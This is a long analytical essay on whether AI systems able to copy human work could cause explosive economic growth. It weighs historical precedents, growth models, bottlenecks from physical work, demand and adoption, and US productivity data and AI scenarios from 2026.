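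*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) dates the start of productivity growth in England to about 1600. It infers productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. When plague halved England's population after 1300, labour became scarce and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity cannot have improved much in between. Population and wages then rose together, which is possible only if workers were producing more. On these estimates, productivity grew by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

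These numbers depend on how the model treats land. In the 2021 draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduces, growth was 4 percent a decade until 1810 and then accelerated rapidly. The published version allows land to become less important as coal and steam replaced energy from fields and forests. With this change, Bouscasse and colleagues find a much smaller break in productivity in 1810, and much of the extra growth in output comes instead from the economy's reduced dependence on land.

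Suppose land has a weight of one half in production and everything else has the other half. Doubling the workers and machines on the same land then raises output by 41 percent. If the weight of land falls to one tenth, the same doubling raises output by 87 percent. Growth speeds up even without faster invention, because land, which cannot grow, matters less to production.

This is probably the best historical parallel for copied workers. Human labour is now the input that saving cannot increase, as land was then, and copies would reduce the economy's dependence on human labour. The later history of land also resembles what Restrepo predicts for wages. English land rents rose modestly after 1760 while the rest of the economy grew very rapidly, so landowners received a shrinking share of income without becoming poorer. The shift away from land took about a century, but the parallel is no guide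 to how long a shift away from human labour would take.

### Why steam and electricity took so long

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. By 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power in Britain, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Crafts finds that steam added very little to growth before 1830 and added the most in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, some 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Early engines burned too much coal to be worthwhile in most places, and engineers needed decades to build reliable high-pressure boilers. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

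Steam power was also too small a part of the economy to raise growth much. The real annual cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. For all the horsepower in use by 1910, that saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP, which is equivalent to 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the forty years.

The same calculation gives a much larger result for labour, which receives about two-thirds of income in rich countries. If copies could halve the cost of all work, the saving would be a third of GDP, or 18 times as much. That would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth if spread over forty years, and nearly 3 points a year if spread over ten. Steam's history is therefore a poor guide to how much copied labour could eventually add, but it does show that the speed of adoption can matter as much as the size of the gain.

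Steam was slow partly because the technology improved slowly. Engines in the early twentieth century used about a fifteenth as much coal for the same work as those in use before Watt. This improvement took roughly 140 years. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by the same factor in little more than a year. Railways are a better guide to what happens once a technology works. The first major line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. By 1855 the railways were worth 30 percent of a year's GDP. Their largest contribution to growth also came fairly quickly, though it did not transform the overall growth rate.

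Electricity spread faster than steam, but its main boost to American growth still came only about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so its owner had to arrange the machines around the shafts. Many factories at first simply replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Rebuilding was worthwhile mainly when an old factory needed replacing anyway.

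Copies could enter firms in both of these ways. An AI worker that reads the same emails and fills in the same forms as the person it replaces is like the single large motor, quick to install and useful mostly for cutting costs. Firms would have to reorganise their work to get the advantages that only copies have, such as hundreds of temporary staff who already know the business. David's account gives a good reason to expect these gains to come later. But the wait may be shorter than 40 years, because much of the earlier delay came from buildings and machinery that had not yet worn out, and a firm that works mostly on computers has less of either.

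### Wages during the transition

British real wages stagnated at first, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, while output grew. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the English working class in 1845. The usual explanation is that owners of capital received most of the benefits of the new machines. People who expect AI to hold down wages often cite this precedent.

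Bouscasse and colleagues instead argue that England's population was growing too fast for wages to rise. In their simplest model, wages depend on productivity and land per worker. If land has a weight of one third, doubling the number of workers lowers wages by 21 percent, and productivity growth of 2 percent a decade takes almost 120 years to make up the loss.

If this explanation is right, the precedent resembles copied labour more closely but is no more reassuring, because copies are in effect a very fast-growing population of workers. Suppose copies can do every job, machinery keeps pace with them, and land and other fixed resources have a weight of only 5 percent in production. Each doubling of the workforce then lowers wages by about 3 percent. If the workforce doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 3.5 percent a year just to keep wages level, roughly three times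 the American rate since 1950. The sharp rise in English wages in the nineteenth century is weak evidence that wages would rise again, because industry then still needed its workers and could not copy them.

### What the steady 2 percent means

Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during the 150 years of steady 2 percent annual growth in American output per person, and none of them changed that rate for long. World growth was similarly steady from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum that no single technology had much effect on it.

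Computing is the most relevant case because it looked so much like the start of a new era, yet economic growth did not speed up. Hanson suggests that a new era begins as a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Computer hardware was an excellent candidate by the same test, since it had doubled every one to two years for decades. Hanson adds that most fast-growing activities slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy.

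Sceptics can fairly conclude that a useful, general and rapidly improving technology is not enough to change the growth rate. Hanson once drew a similar conclusion, writing, in a passage Finney quotes, that "it just takes a lot of time" for the world economy to absorb something like the computer. Finney asks how this fits with Hanson's forecast of a sudden new era. The likely answer is that computers did a narrow range of tasks, while the forecast requires machines that do nearly all tasks.

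We would also expect a steady trend if growth depends on the number of researchers. Electricity and computers made researchers more productive, but they didn't let a richer economy produce more of them. If ideas were also getting harder to find, each new technology may have kept growth from falling instead of raising it. The trend is therefore good evidence about AI as a tool that helps people and much weaker evidence about AI that replaces them. Even for tools, the trend is a limited forecast because, as Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* points out, nobody fully understands why growth has been roughly constant since 1900, and it rose a great deal over the longer run. This justifies giving another rise some probability, though not a high one.

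### Whether copies would replace the old economy or need it

Some switches between eras may be sharper than others. Hanson combines the old and new economies with the formula

total output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the two add up. If a is higher, they interfere with each other and the switch is sharp. If a is lower, each makes the other more valuable and the switch is gradual. The best-fitting value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson finds this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industry's technology often improved farming.

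The switch to farming took longer in calendar time. The formula implies that growth took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate, and about 430 years to cover the same part of the switch to industry. But a farming economy doubles fewer than three times in 2,400 years, while an economy growing at Hanson's full industrial rate would double 68 times in 430. The two values of a give very different results when applied to a future switch.

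| Doubling time of the new era | Switch as gradual as industry's | Switch as sharp as farming's |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| 18 months, as in Hanson's 2001 model | 110 years | 4 years |

The essay that Finney reproduces describes the first of these cases year by year. World growth is 6 percent in 2040 and 8 percent in 2042, then rises through 14, 50 and 150 percent to 500 percent in 2046. This switch is gradual only compared with the switch to farming. If growth in the new era were more modest, a gradual switch would take more than a century, and the people living through it might see nothing more dramatic than Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario.

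In a third possible outcome, the new era never takes over. Hanson's formula has the same form as the one for combining machine and human work, with a in place of ρ. His value of a for industry corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ of about 1.1. If σ is below 1, a is negative and the slower economy permanently limits overall growth. The σ in Jones and Tonetti's model applies to tasks, not whole economies, so their 0.3 cannot simply replace Hanson's 1.1. Still, Hanson's estimate for industry is close to 1, the boundary between a slow transition and none.

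The evidence that the switch to farming was abrupt is particularly thin. Kremer's table has only four population figures for the seven thousand years from 10,000 to 3000 BC (4, 5, 7 and 14 million), and a different guess for any one could make the switch look much more gradual. Hanson's explanation is more persuasive than his estimate. A farming village could feed itself and found new villages without hunters, so farming could spread at its own pace, but a cotton mill needed food, fibre and workers from outside and could not grow much faster than the economy that supplied them.

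Today's AI is closer to the mill, because copies depend on people to build chip factories and power stations, and the copies' owners depend on people to buy what the copies produce. The farming comparison would fit only if copies and robots could run the whole chain from mining to finished chips. Even then, the new economy would need land, energy and permission to build.

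## Whether physical work, demand and institutions hold output back

Even if copies did nearly all cognitive work well and cheaply, somebody would still have to lay the cables, buy the extra output and approve the permits. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They agree that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion, because automation stops labour from being a bottleneck. But that result needs five assumptions, and in their view all five have to hold:

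1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not on messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Fast growth probably doesn't require automated research, because once machines can do all the work of making more machines, an economy can grow very fast with the technology it already has. Cyberattacks would keep growth down only if they got worse every year. If they destroyed 5 percent of output each year, output would be 5 percent lower than otherwise but would grow just as fast. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the first three assumptions.

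An explosion is more likely if it requires fewer assumptions. If each assumption independently had a 60 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 8 percent, while the chance that the first three held would be 22 percent. The chances are probably not independent, though, since AI good enough to automate the whole economy would also help firms find things to sell.

Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so a long enough delay would prove them right even if nothing ultimately capped growth. The wager Moll joined, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), runs only to the end of 2033.

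### Copies compared with a million new workers

Moll and Imas also argue that AI is different from a million new workers joining the economy. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects AI workers to spread much as newly arrived skilled labourers would, rather than as cars or trains did.

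A small number of AI copies would raise output about as much as the same number of human newcomers, but a large number would raise it less. The American workforce is about 170 million people, and suppose half of them do jobs that a person could do remotely. A million newcomers spread across all jobs would raise output by about 0.4 percent, and so would a million copies that could do only the remote jobs, if each did one person's work. With 100 million of each, the newcomers would raise output by 28 percent and the copies by 15 percent, because the copies would crowd into the remote jobs and leave shortages in the rest. These estimates assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, that firms add no machinery and that nobody changes jobs.

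Newcomers would also spend most of their wages, adding to demand as well as labour. A copy's income goes to its owner, who may not spend it. A newcomer can hold a licence, sign a contract and answer for mistakes, but the law has to decide who does these things for a copy. These differences in physical work, spending and legal standing correspond to the main limits that remain once mental work is cheap.

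### Physical work and computing power

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* divides Restrepo's economy into cognitive and physical tasks. In its numerical example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. The physical figure is ten million times larger because a robot needs computing to see, predict and control its movements in real time. Output is the square root of the product of the two kinds of work, and at first about 500,000 people do all the work.

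Compute starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22 percent a year. After 11.5 years, it can do all the cognitive work, and labour's share of income has fallen from 100 percent to 50 percent. People keep the physical work for 92 years, after which labour's share falls to zero.

A unit error accounts for most of the 92 years. The world's AI chips could perform about 10²² operations per second in 2025, but the example enters this figure as operations per year, which understates compute by a factor of about 32 million. The number of workers is also much too small for a model of the world economy, and this error has the opposite effect. The table corrects the inputs one at a time, keeping the earlier corrections.

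| Change to the example | Years until compute can do all the physical work |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| Compute of 10²² operations a second | 6 |
| 3.5 billion workers | 50 |
| Compute growing 2.5-fold a year, as newly sold chips recently have | 11 |

The last row shows that even a ten-million-fold gap in computing costs could close in about a decade. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows how much computing skilled physical work needs, and compute cannot grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely.

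The paper also considers a case in which no amount of compute can automate some physical tasks. Labour's share then stays permanently at 50 percent, and output grows about half as fast as compute, or roughly 10 percent a year in the example. Growth can stay this high because the example sets σ at 1. With σ below 1, these tasks would act as weak links and eventually cap output.

### Robots that build robots

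AI also needs robot hardware to do physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* observes that the argument for explosive growth gets vaguer when it turns to such work, because forecasters mostly assume that cognitive advances will carry over into the physical world. Binder tries to fill that gap with industrial data.

Binder thinks the main obstacle to automating physical work has been control, not hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines operated remotely by people have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The remote-controlled machines show that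 a machine with a competent controller can do skilled physical work. They are weaker evidence that it can do so quickly or cheaply, because companies used them mainly where a person could not go.

The hardware is getting cheaper. Unitree, a robot maker, sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for the full-sized Optimus. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot saves $30 every hour, day and night, by doing the work of about four full-time employees. If it replaced only one person's 40-hour week, it would take 25 weeks to pay for itself.

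Controlling the robot also costs money. Suppose it takes as much computing as running one copy of a leading model. At the current price of about $50 an hour, the robot would cost more than the worker. At the estimated running cost of $14 an hour, it would save $16 an hour and pay for itself in 11 weeks of continuous work. Robot control may need much less computing or much more, so its cost is a larger uncertainty than the price of the body.

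Binder uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017 to work out how fast such machines could multiply. These tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Together they show what is needed to make each product. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. His method is to find a mix of industries in which the output of every product exceeds the amount used up in production by the same proportion, so that all the industries can keep growing at the same rate.

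Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year using only the methods of 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the total cost. The factories where the robots work cost far more. Erdil and Besiroglu's result depends far more on the price of an AI worker, because their AI workers use almost no other equipment.

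The result also seems to conflict with the finding that growth would stay below 1 percent if every AI worker needed as much capital as an American worker. The two results probably differ because much of America's capital is homes, shops and offices, which an economy of robots building robots doesn't need. Binder's fastest-growing economy makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and almost nothing for people to consume.

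The share of output reinvested in production is therefore crucial. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. The table extends this estimate, assuming that growth is proportional to the share reinvested after replacing worn-out equipment.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 months | 130% |
| 50% | 20 months | 52% |
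| 40% | 25 months | 39% |
| 20% | 50 months | 18% |

People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder expects that share to fall because new factories would no longer need workers to staff them, and because countries and companies would reinvest to keep up with their rivals. If it did not fall, the industrial explosion would be about as fast as the 20 percent growth Trammell and Korinek found with full automation and scarce land.

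The first years would be slower in any case, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make them. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years, growing 19 percent a year, and then doubles again in two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

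Some tasks may resist automation. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the others could keep production growing until it was 20 times as large. If production doubled every year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the remaining tasks. If it doubled every 20 months, they would have about seven. Either would be a short time to automate tasks that had resisted every earlier attempt.

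Materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in the tables, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow the rest of the economy. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had doubled a few times, however, and an economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

All of this assumes AI that can do every cognitive job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Once such AI exists, physical work would probably delay fast growth by several years. It would cap growth only if machines still could not do some tasks after the economy had put most of its output into building machines.

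### Whether anyone buys the output

An economy that reinvests most of its output sells little to consumers. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, argues that large-scale automation raises investment as a share of output and may shrink the consumer market that rewards AI innovation. This could undermine further automation.

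Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people consume 80 of them. Automation then doubles output to 200, but 70 percent of it goes to investment, so people consume only 60 units, a quarter less than before. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes how productivity could then stall even though the technology would allow more, because firms that foresee the smaller market may find it unprofitable to automate another task. The report explores this with a task model in which two kinds of households spend different shares of an extra dollar.

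In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the opposite problem, in which nobody invests what the owners save, with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Machines take over fishing, and the workers move to harvesting coconuts. Then machines take over that too, and the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items, although its machines could produce 10,000.

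Imas turns this into a simple calculation. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. Labour receives 60 percent of income at first, so people on average spend 62 cents of an extra dollar. Some spending does not depend on income, and this baseline is 38 units. Total output is then

38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

Now AI cuts labour's share to 5 percent. People on average spend only 23.5 cents of an extra dollar, and lower prices raise the baseline only to 40:

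40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52.

Output falls by almost half, but this result is very sensitive to how much more people buy when prices fall. If the baseline rose to 57, output would shrink only if labour's share fell below about 33 percent. If the baseline rose above 80, output would grow even if labour's share fell to zero.

The calculation also leaves out investment, such as spending on a new factory, which adds to demand just as consumer spending does. In a version with investment, Imas finds that investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at its old level. Normally, interest rates would fall until firms wanted to borrow what the owners saved. If rates could not fall far enough, output would drop to about 37.

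Imas considers it unrealistic to invest more than half of output without many more profitable projects. But Binder's economy doubles every 20 months at that rate of investment, and a robot that pays for itself within a few months is a very profitable project. The two accounts cannot both be right about the same economy. Owners have good reason to invest their savings if machines repay their cost quickly, but the machines will stop doing so if nobody wants the final product.

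Rungcharoenkitkul already assumes a great deal of investment, so the argument is harder to answer by pointing out that investment is demand. Innovation might shift from consumer goods to machines, whose makers would have a growing market. That could continue as long as owners expected demand for the eventual output, or valued larger factories for other reasons, such as military strength. How long they would keep expecting that demand is largely a guess.

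Consumers are also unlikely to run out of wants soon. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Imas notes that air conditioning, international travel and video games were once unimaginable, and that wealthy owners might spend heavily on life extension, for example. Most people, however, would lack income. A government could provide it through a fund that owns part of the capital and pays everyone a share, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. Imas concludes that demand will probably slow growth but not reverse it.

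Weak demand is therefore better seen as something that can slow growth than as a permanent limit, since governments can do a good deal about it. They could also make the wrong correction, because the problem may be too little saving rather than the excess saving on Imas's island. In *Robots Are Us*, a model by Benzell and colleagues that Imas describes, automation lowers wages, young workers save less, and the stock of machines shrinks.

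### Work that people want from other people

Owners and workers might also spend their extra income on things that machines do not make. The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that economic value comes from meeting human needs, and that technologies stop driving growth once they meet those needs cheaply. Printing now makes up 0.5 percent of British GDP, and electricity generation about 2 percent, though a monk in 1450 might have expected printing to become the main source of growth. Europe's scribes produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books.

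Coyle expects AI's share of spending to shrink as electricity's did. As machine output becomes almost free, people would value relationships, trust and handmade goods more. The comparison is fair for shares of spending, but electricity's share is small partly because much of what it powers counts as something else, such as manufacturing or entertainment. AI could also do much of the work that people turned to after electricity became cheap.

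The preference for human work limits growth less when people readily accept a substitute. Suppose people initially spend 30 percent of their income on things only other people can provide. The supply of those things stays fixed, while machine-made output doubles every year. The table shows growth in total consumption and the share of spending on human-provided things.

| Year | Growth, σ = 0.5 | Human share of spending | Growth, σ = 2 | Human share of spending |
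|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 46% | 66% | 23% |
| 3 | 23% | 77% | 80% | 13% |
| 5 | 7% | 93% | 89% | 7% |

Growth keeps accelerating when people readily accept substitutes, but when they don't, it is very fast for three years and then fades, and consumption never quite reaches 3.3 times its starting level. Trammell and Korinek's example of handmade goods belongs on the right of the table, which counts against Coyle's prediction about them. Care for a dying parent may well belong on the left. Most economies would have both kinds of goods and services, and spending on each would depend on who had the income.

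A preference for human work can therefore cap growth in consumption even when machines can do everything, but it does not stop the machines from producing more. Korinek, in 2026 slides on the Bank of England's website, imagines a human economy and an AI economy developing in parallel. If most of the AI economy's output went into more machines, GDP could grow quickly while people's consumption grew slowly, because GDP includes investment. If machines mostly supplied consumers, they could produce huge quantities of goods that soon made up only a small share of spending, and GDP growth would look modest.

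Binder avoids this problem by counting physical output without converting it into GDP, since an industrial explosion would upend the prices used for the conversion. Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may miss some of what people gain from AI. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence goes further in an article by Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don’t*, saying that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics, though it could widen inequality. Binder's doubling factories and Moll and Imas's single-digit GDP growth could therefore coexist for a while.

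### How fast firms and governments adapt

Firms would also need time to make use of the copies. In the Kent Clark Center's survey of economists, *AI and Growth*, Daron Acemoglu of MIT argues that large effects on growth require applications that raise productivity, which take time to perfect and then to adopt in complex organisations. He also writes that such applications do not exist yet, though that no longer fairly describes AI coding tools. His point about adoption holds up better. Verschuere and Cameron, whose working paper *ProMarket* describes, think that forecasters pay too much attention to what AI can do now, and too little to how fast it spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach. Their model gives long-run gains of roughly $2 trillion, which would raise the level of output but would not amount to explosive growth.

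Adoption also varies widely between countries. About 12 percent of Thai firms use AI, compared with 43 percent of American ones, according to a World Bank economist in Bangkokbiznews' *เวิลด์แบงก์ชี้ ‘AI ไม่ต้องใหญ่ ชู ‘Small AI’ ปลดล็อกเศรษฐกิจไทย* (2026). The economist adds that 80 percent do not expect AI to make them more productive. These figures count firms that use AI for anything, so they are weak evidence of how much work it does. But world output cannot double every year if firms in most countries see no reason to change.

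Moll and Imas suspect that optimists extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. An AI researcher whose job has changed completely in two years may expect a hospital or a building firm to change as quickly. The researcher works in a young company where nearly everything already happens on a computer, and can try a new tool without a regulator's approval.

New companies might avoid much of the delay. An insurer that began with AI workers would have no departments to reorganise and could take customers from older insurers that had not adapted. Similarly, factory owners who kept their old shafts and belts eventually faced competitors with better buildings. Binder adds that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, which suggests that at least software can reach users quickly.

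Competition still takes time. A new company that started with 0.1 percent of a market and doubled its share every year would need nine years to reach half of it. It would also need capital, customers who trusted it and, in insurance, a licence. In industries such as construction and health care, it would also need equipment and premises. New AI companies could therefore shorten the delay considerably in software and finance, but much less in work done at a particular place.

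Binder considers slow adoption a minor matter because nobody knows whether AI able to do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few more years are small compared with that uncertainty. This is reasonable for a claim about the century, but a few years matter a great deal over the 15 years that Moll and Imas consider. If such AI arrived in 2030 and firms then needed ten years to adopt it, rapid growth would begin only at the end of those 15 years.

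Governments could add to the delay. According to Binder, the American government temporarily imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of the hacking abilities of leading models. The risk of cyberattacks therefore slowed the spread of AI even though no attack on the economy had occurred.

Binder doubts that regulation could permanently stop an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build factories in the next one, and if the United States gave up robots while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. A worldwide ban would have to keep every country from importing or developing the technology. This argument is strong for goods that can be shipped but weaker for housing, health care and schooling, where a government that restricts robots does not lose the work to its neighbours. Its citizens keep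 paying more for the same services, and if those services make up most of their spending, the restriction can hold down growth for as long as voters support it.

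## What output, productivity and forecasts show so far

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the second quarter's rate, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months, which would amount to 4.3 percent if that pace held for a full year. Quarterly growth varies a lot, and was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

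The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in one quarter in US businesses outside farming. But that quarter accounted for about half of the past year's gain, and growth over a longer period looks ordinary.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
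| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Past year | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade and is now close to its long-run average. Even that rate may overstate technological progress, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or work their existing staff and machines harder. Correcting for this extra effort matters most when demand surges while total hours stay flat, as happened in the third quarter.

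Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year, about twice as fast as in business as a whole. If that continued for several years, it would be hard to explain without AI. But this is one year of a volatile series, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same period.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise output through company spending on data centres or by helping people and firms get more done. A boom in data-centre construction can happen whether or not AI copies can replace workers, so it is weak evidence of a new growth era.

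*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the boom's effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, so the direct contribution was about 0.3 percent. The model's full estimate of the spending's effect is also about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total to 0.6 percent, or less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over the roughly two years since the boom began.

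These estimates may be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its equations rely on data from calm periods. But imports would limit the effect in any model, and they can also make AI look more important in the quarterly figures than it is. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter, faster than GDP, but that measure includes imported chips.

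Furman leaves the benefits of using AI out of the simulation and calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. They also think most of the transition is still ahead.

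### Why ordinary data are weak evidence

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people's work that AI could affect in mid-2026 at 14 percent, and assumes that people actually use it in 10 percent of those cases, so AI takes part in 1.4 percent of the work. It also assumes that AI cuts the cost of that work by 26 to 36 percent and that labour receives 60 percent of national income. Under the paper's formula, which measures savings in logarithms, AI should have raised productivity by a total of 0.25 to 0.38 percent by now.

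AI's expected contribution to productivity so far is too small to see in the national statistics. It is about as large as one revision to one quarter's data. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, the estimated level of productivity rose by 0.3 percent.

Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios in which the share of work that AI takes part in rises from the same 1.4 percent to 4, 12 or 30 percent by 2030. This requires the share to grow by about 35, 85 or 140 percent a year. Almost all of the difference in output between the scenarios appears after 2027. They differ sooner in AI's share of the work, which is about 1.9, 2.8 or 4.5 percent by mid-2027 according to the paper's equations.

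Measured productivity can even fall while firms learn to use a new technology. Suppose 5 of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. The firm sells less that year, and the statistics mostly don't count the new procedures as output. The gain shows up later, so a graph of productivity over time looks like a J. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses this J-curve to explain why AI might do little for measured productivity at first. The gain could take a long time to appear, as it did with electrification.

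Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposite view, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and the economy has entered the rising part of the J-curve. The past year's growth of 2.4 percent barely supports this. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse any disappointing number. Flat growth will become stronger evidence against the fastest scenario the longer it lasts. If productivity were still growing by 2 percent a year in 2029, that scenario would be wrong.

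### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for their employer, The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI. The scenarios are meant to show what different assumptions imply and have no probabilities attached.

The model puts about 62 percent of workers in cognitive occupations such as management, sales, office work and the professions, and the rest in jobs such as construction and cleaning. AI affects only the cognitive occupations. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, so the tasks that AI does not improve limit the gains from those it does. Five numbers describe AI in each scenario: the share of work it could affect, how often people use it for that work, how much it saves each time, how often it works alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

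In the substantial scenario, AI could affect 30 percent of the work by 2030 and people use it in 40 percent of those cases, which gives 12 percent. Each use saves 0.45 in logarithms, or 36 percent of the cost. Multiplying by labour's share of income gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or a rise in productivity of about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent because automated work needs machines, and people respond by building 14 percent more capital than they would have without AI.

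| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those cases in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
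| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it and creates no new tasks for them. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Construction workers and nursing assistants gain because demand for their work rises and displaced office workers are slow to move into those jobs.

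The faster cognitive wages adjust, the more pay cognitive workers lose and the fewer of them lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between the actual wage and the wage at which everyone would have a job closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, they would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed.

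The scenarios show how far investment can ease a bottleneck over a few years. In the extreme scenario, AI does work that accounts for 18 percent of the economy. Under the formula Jones and Tonetti use, making that share infinitely productive would raise output by 22 percent if σ is 0.5. Korinek and colleagues get a 32 percent increase from a finite improvement because their modeled economy also builds 56 percent more capital and some displaced workers find other jobs.

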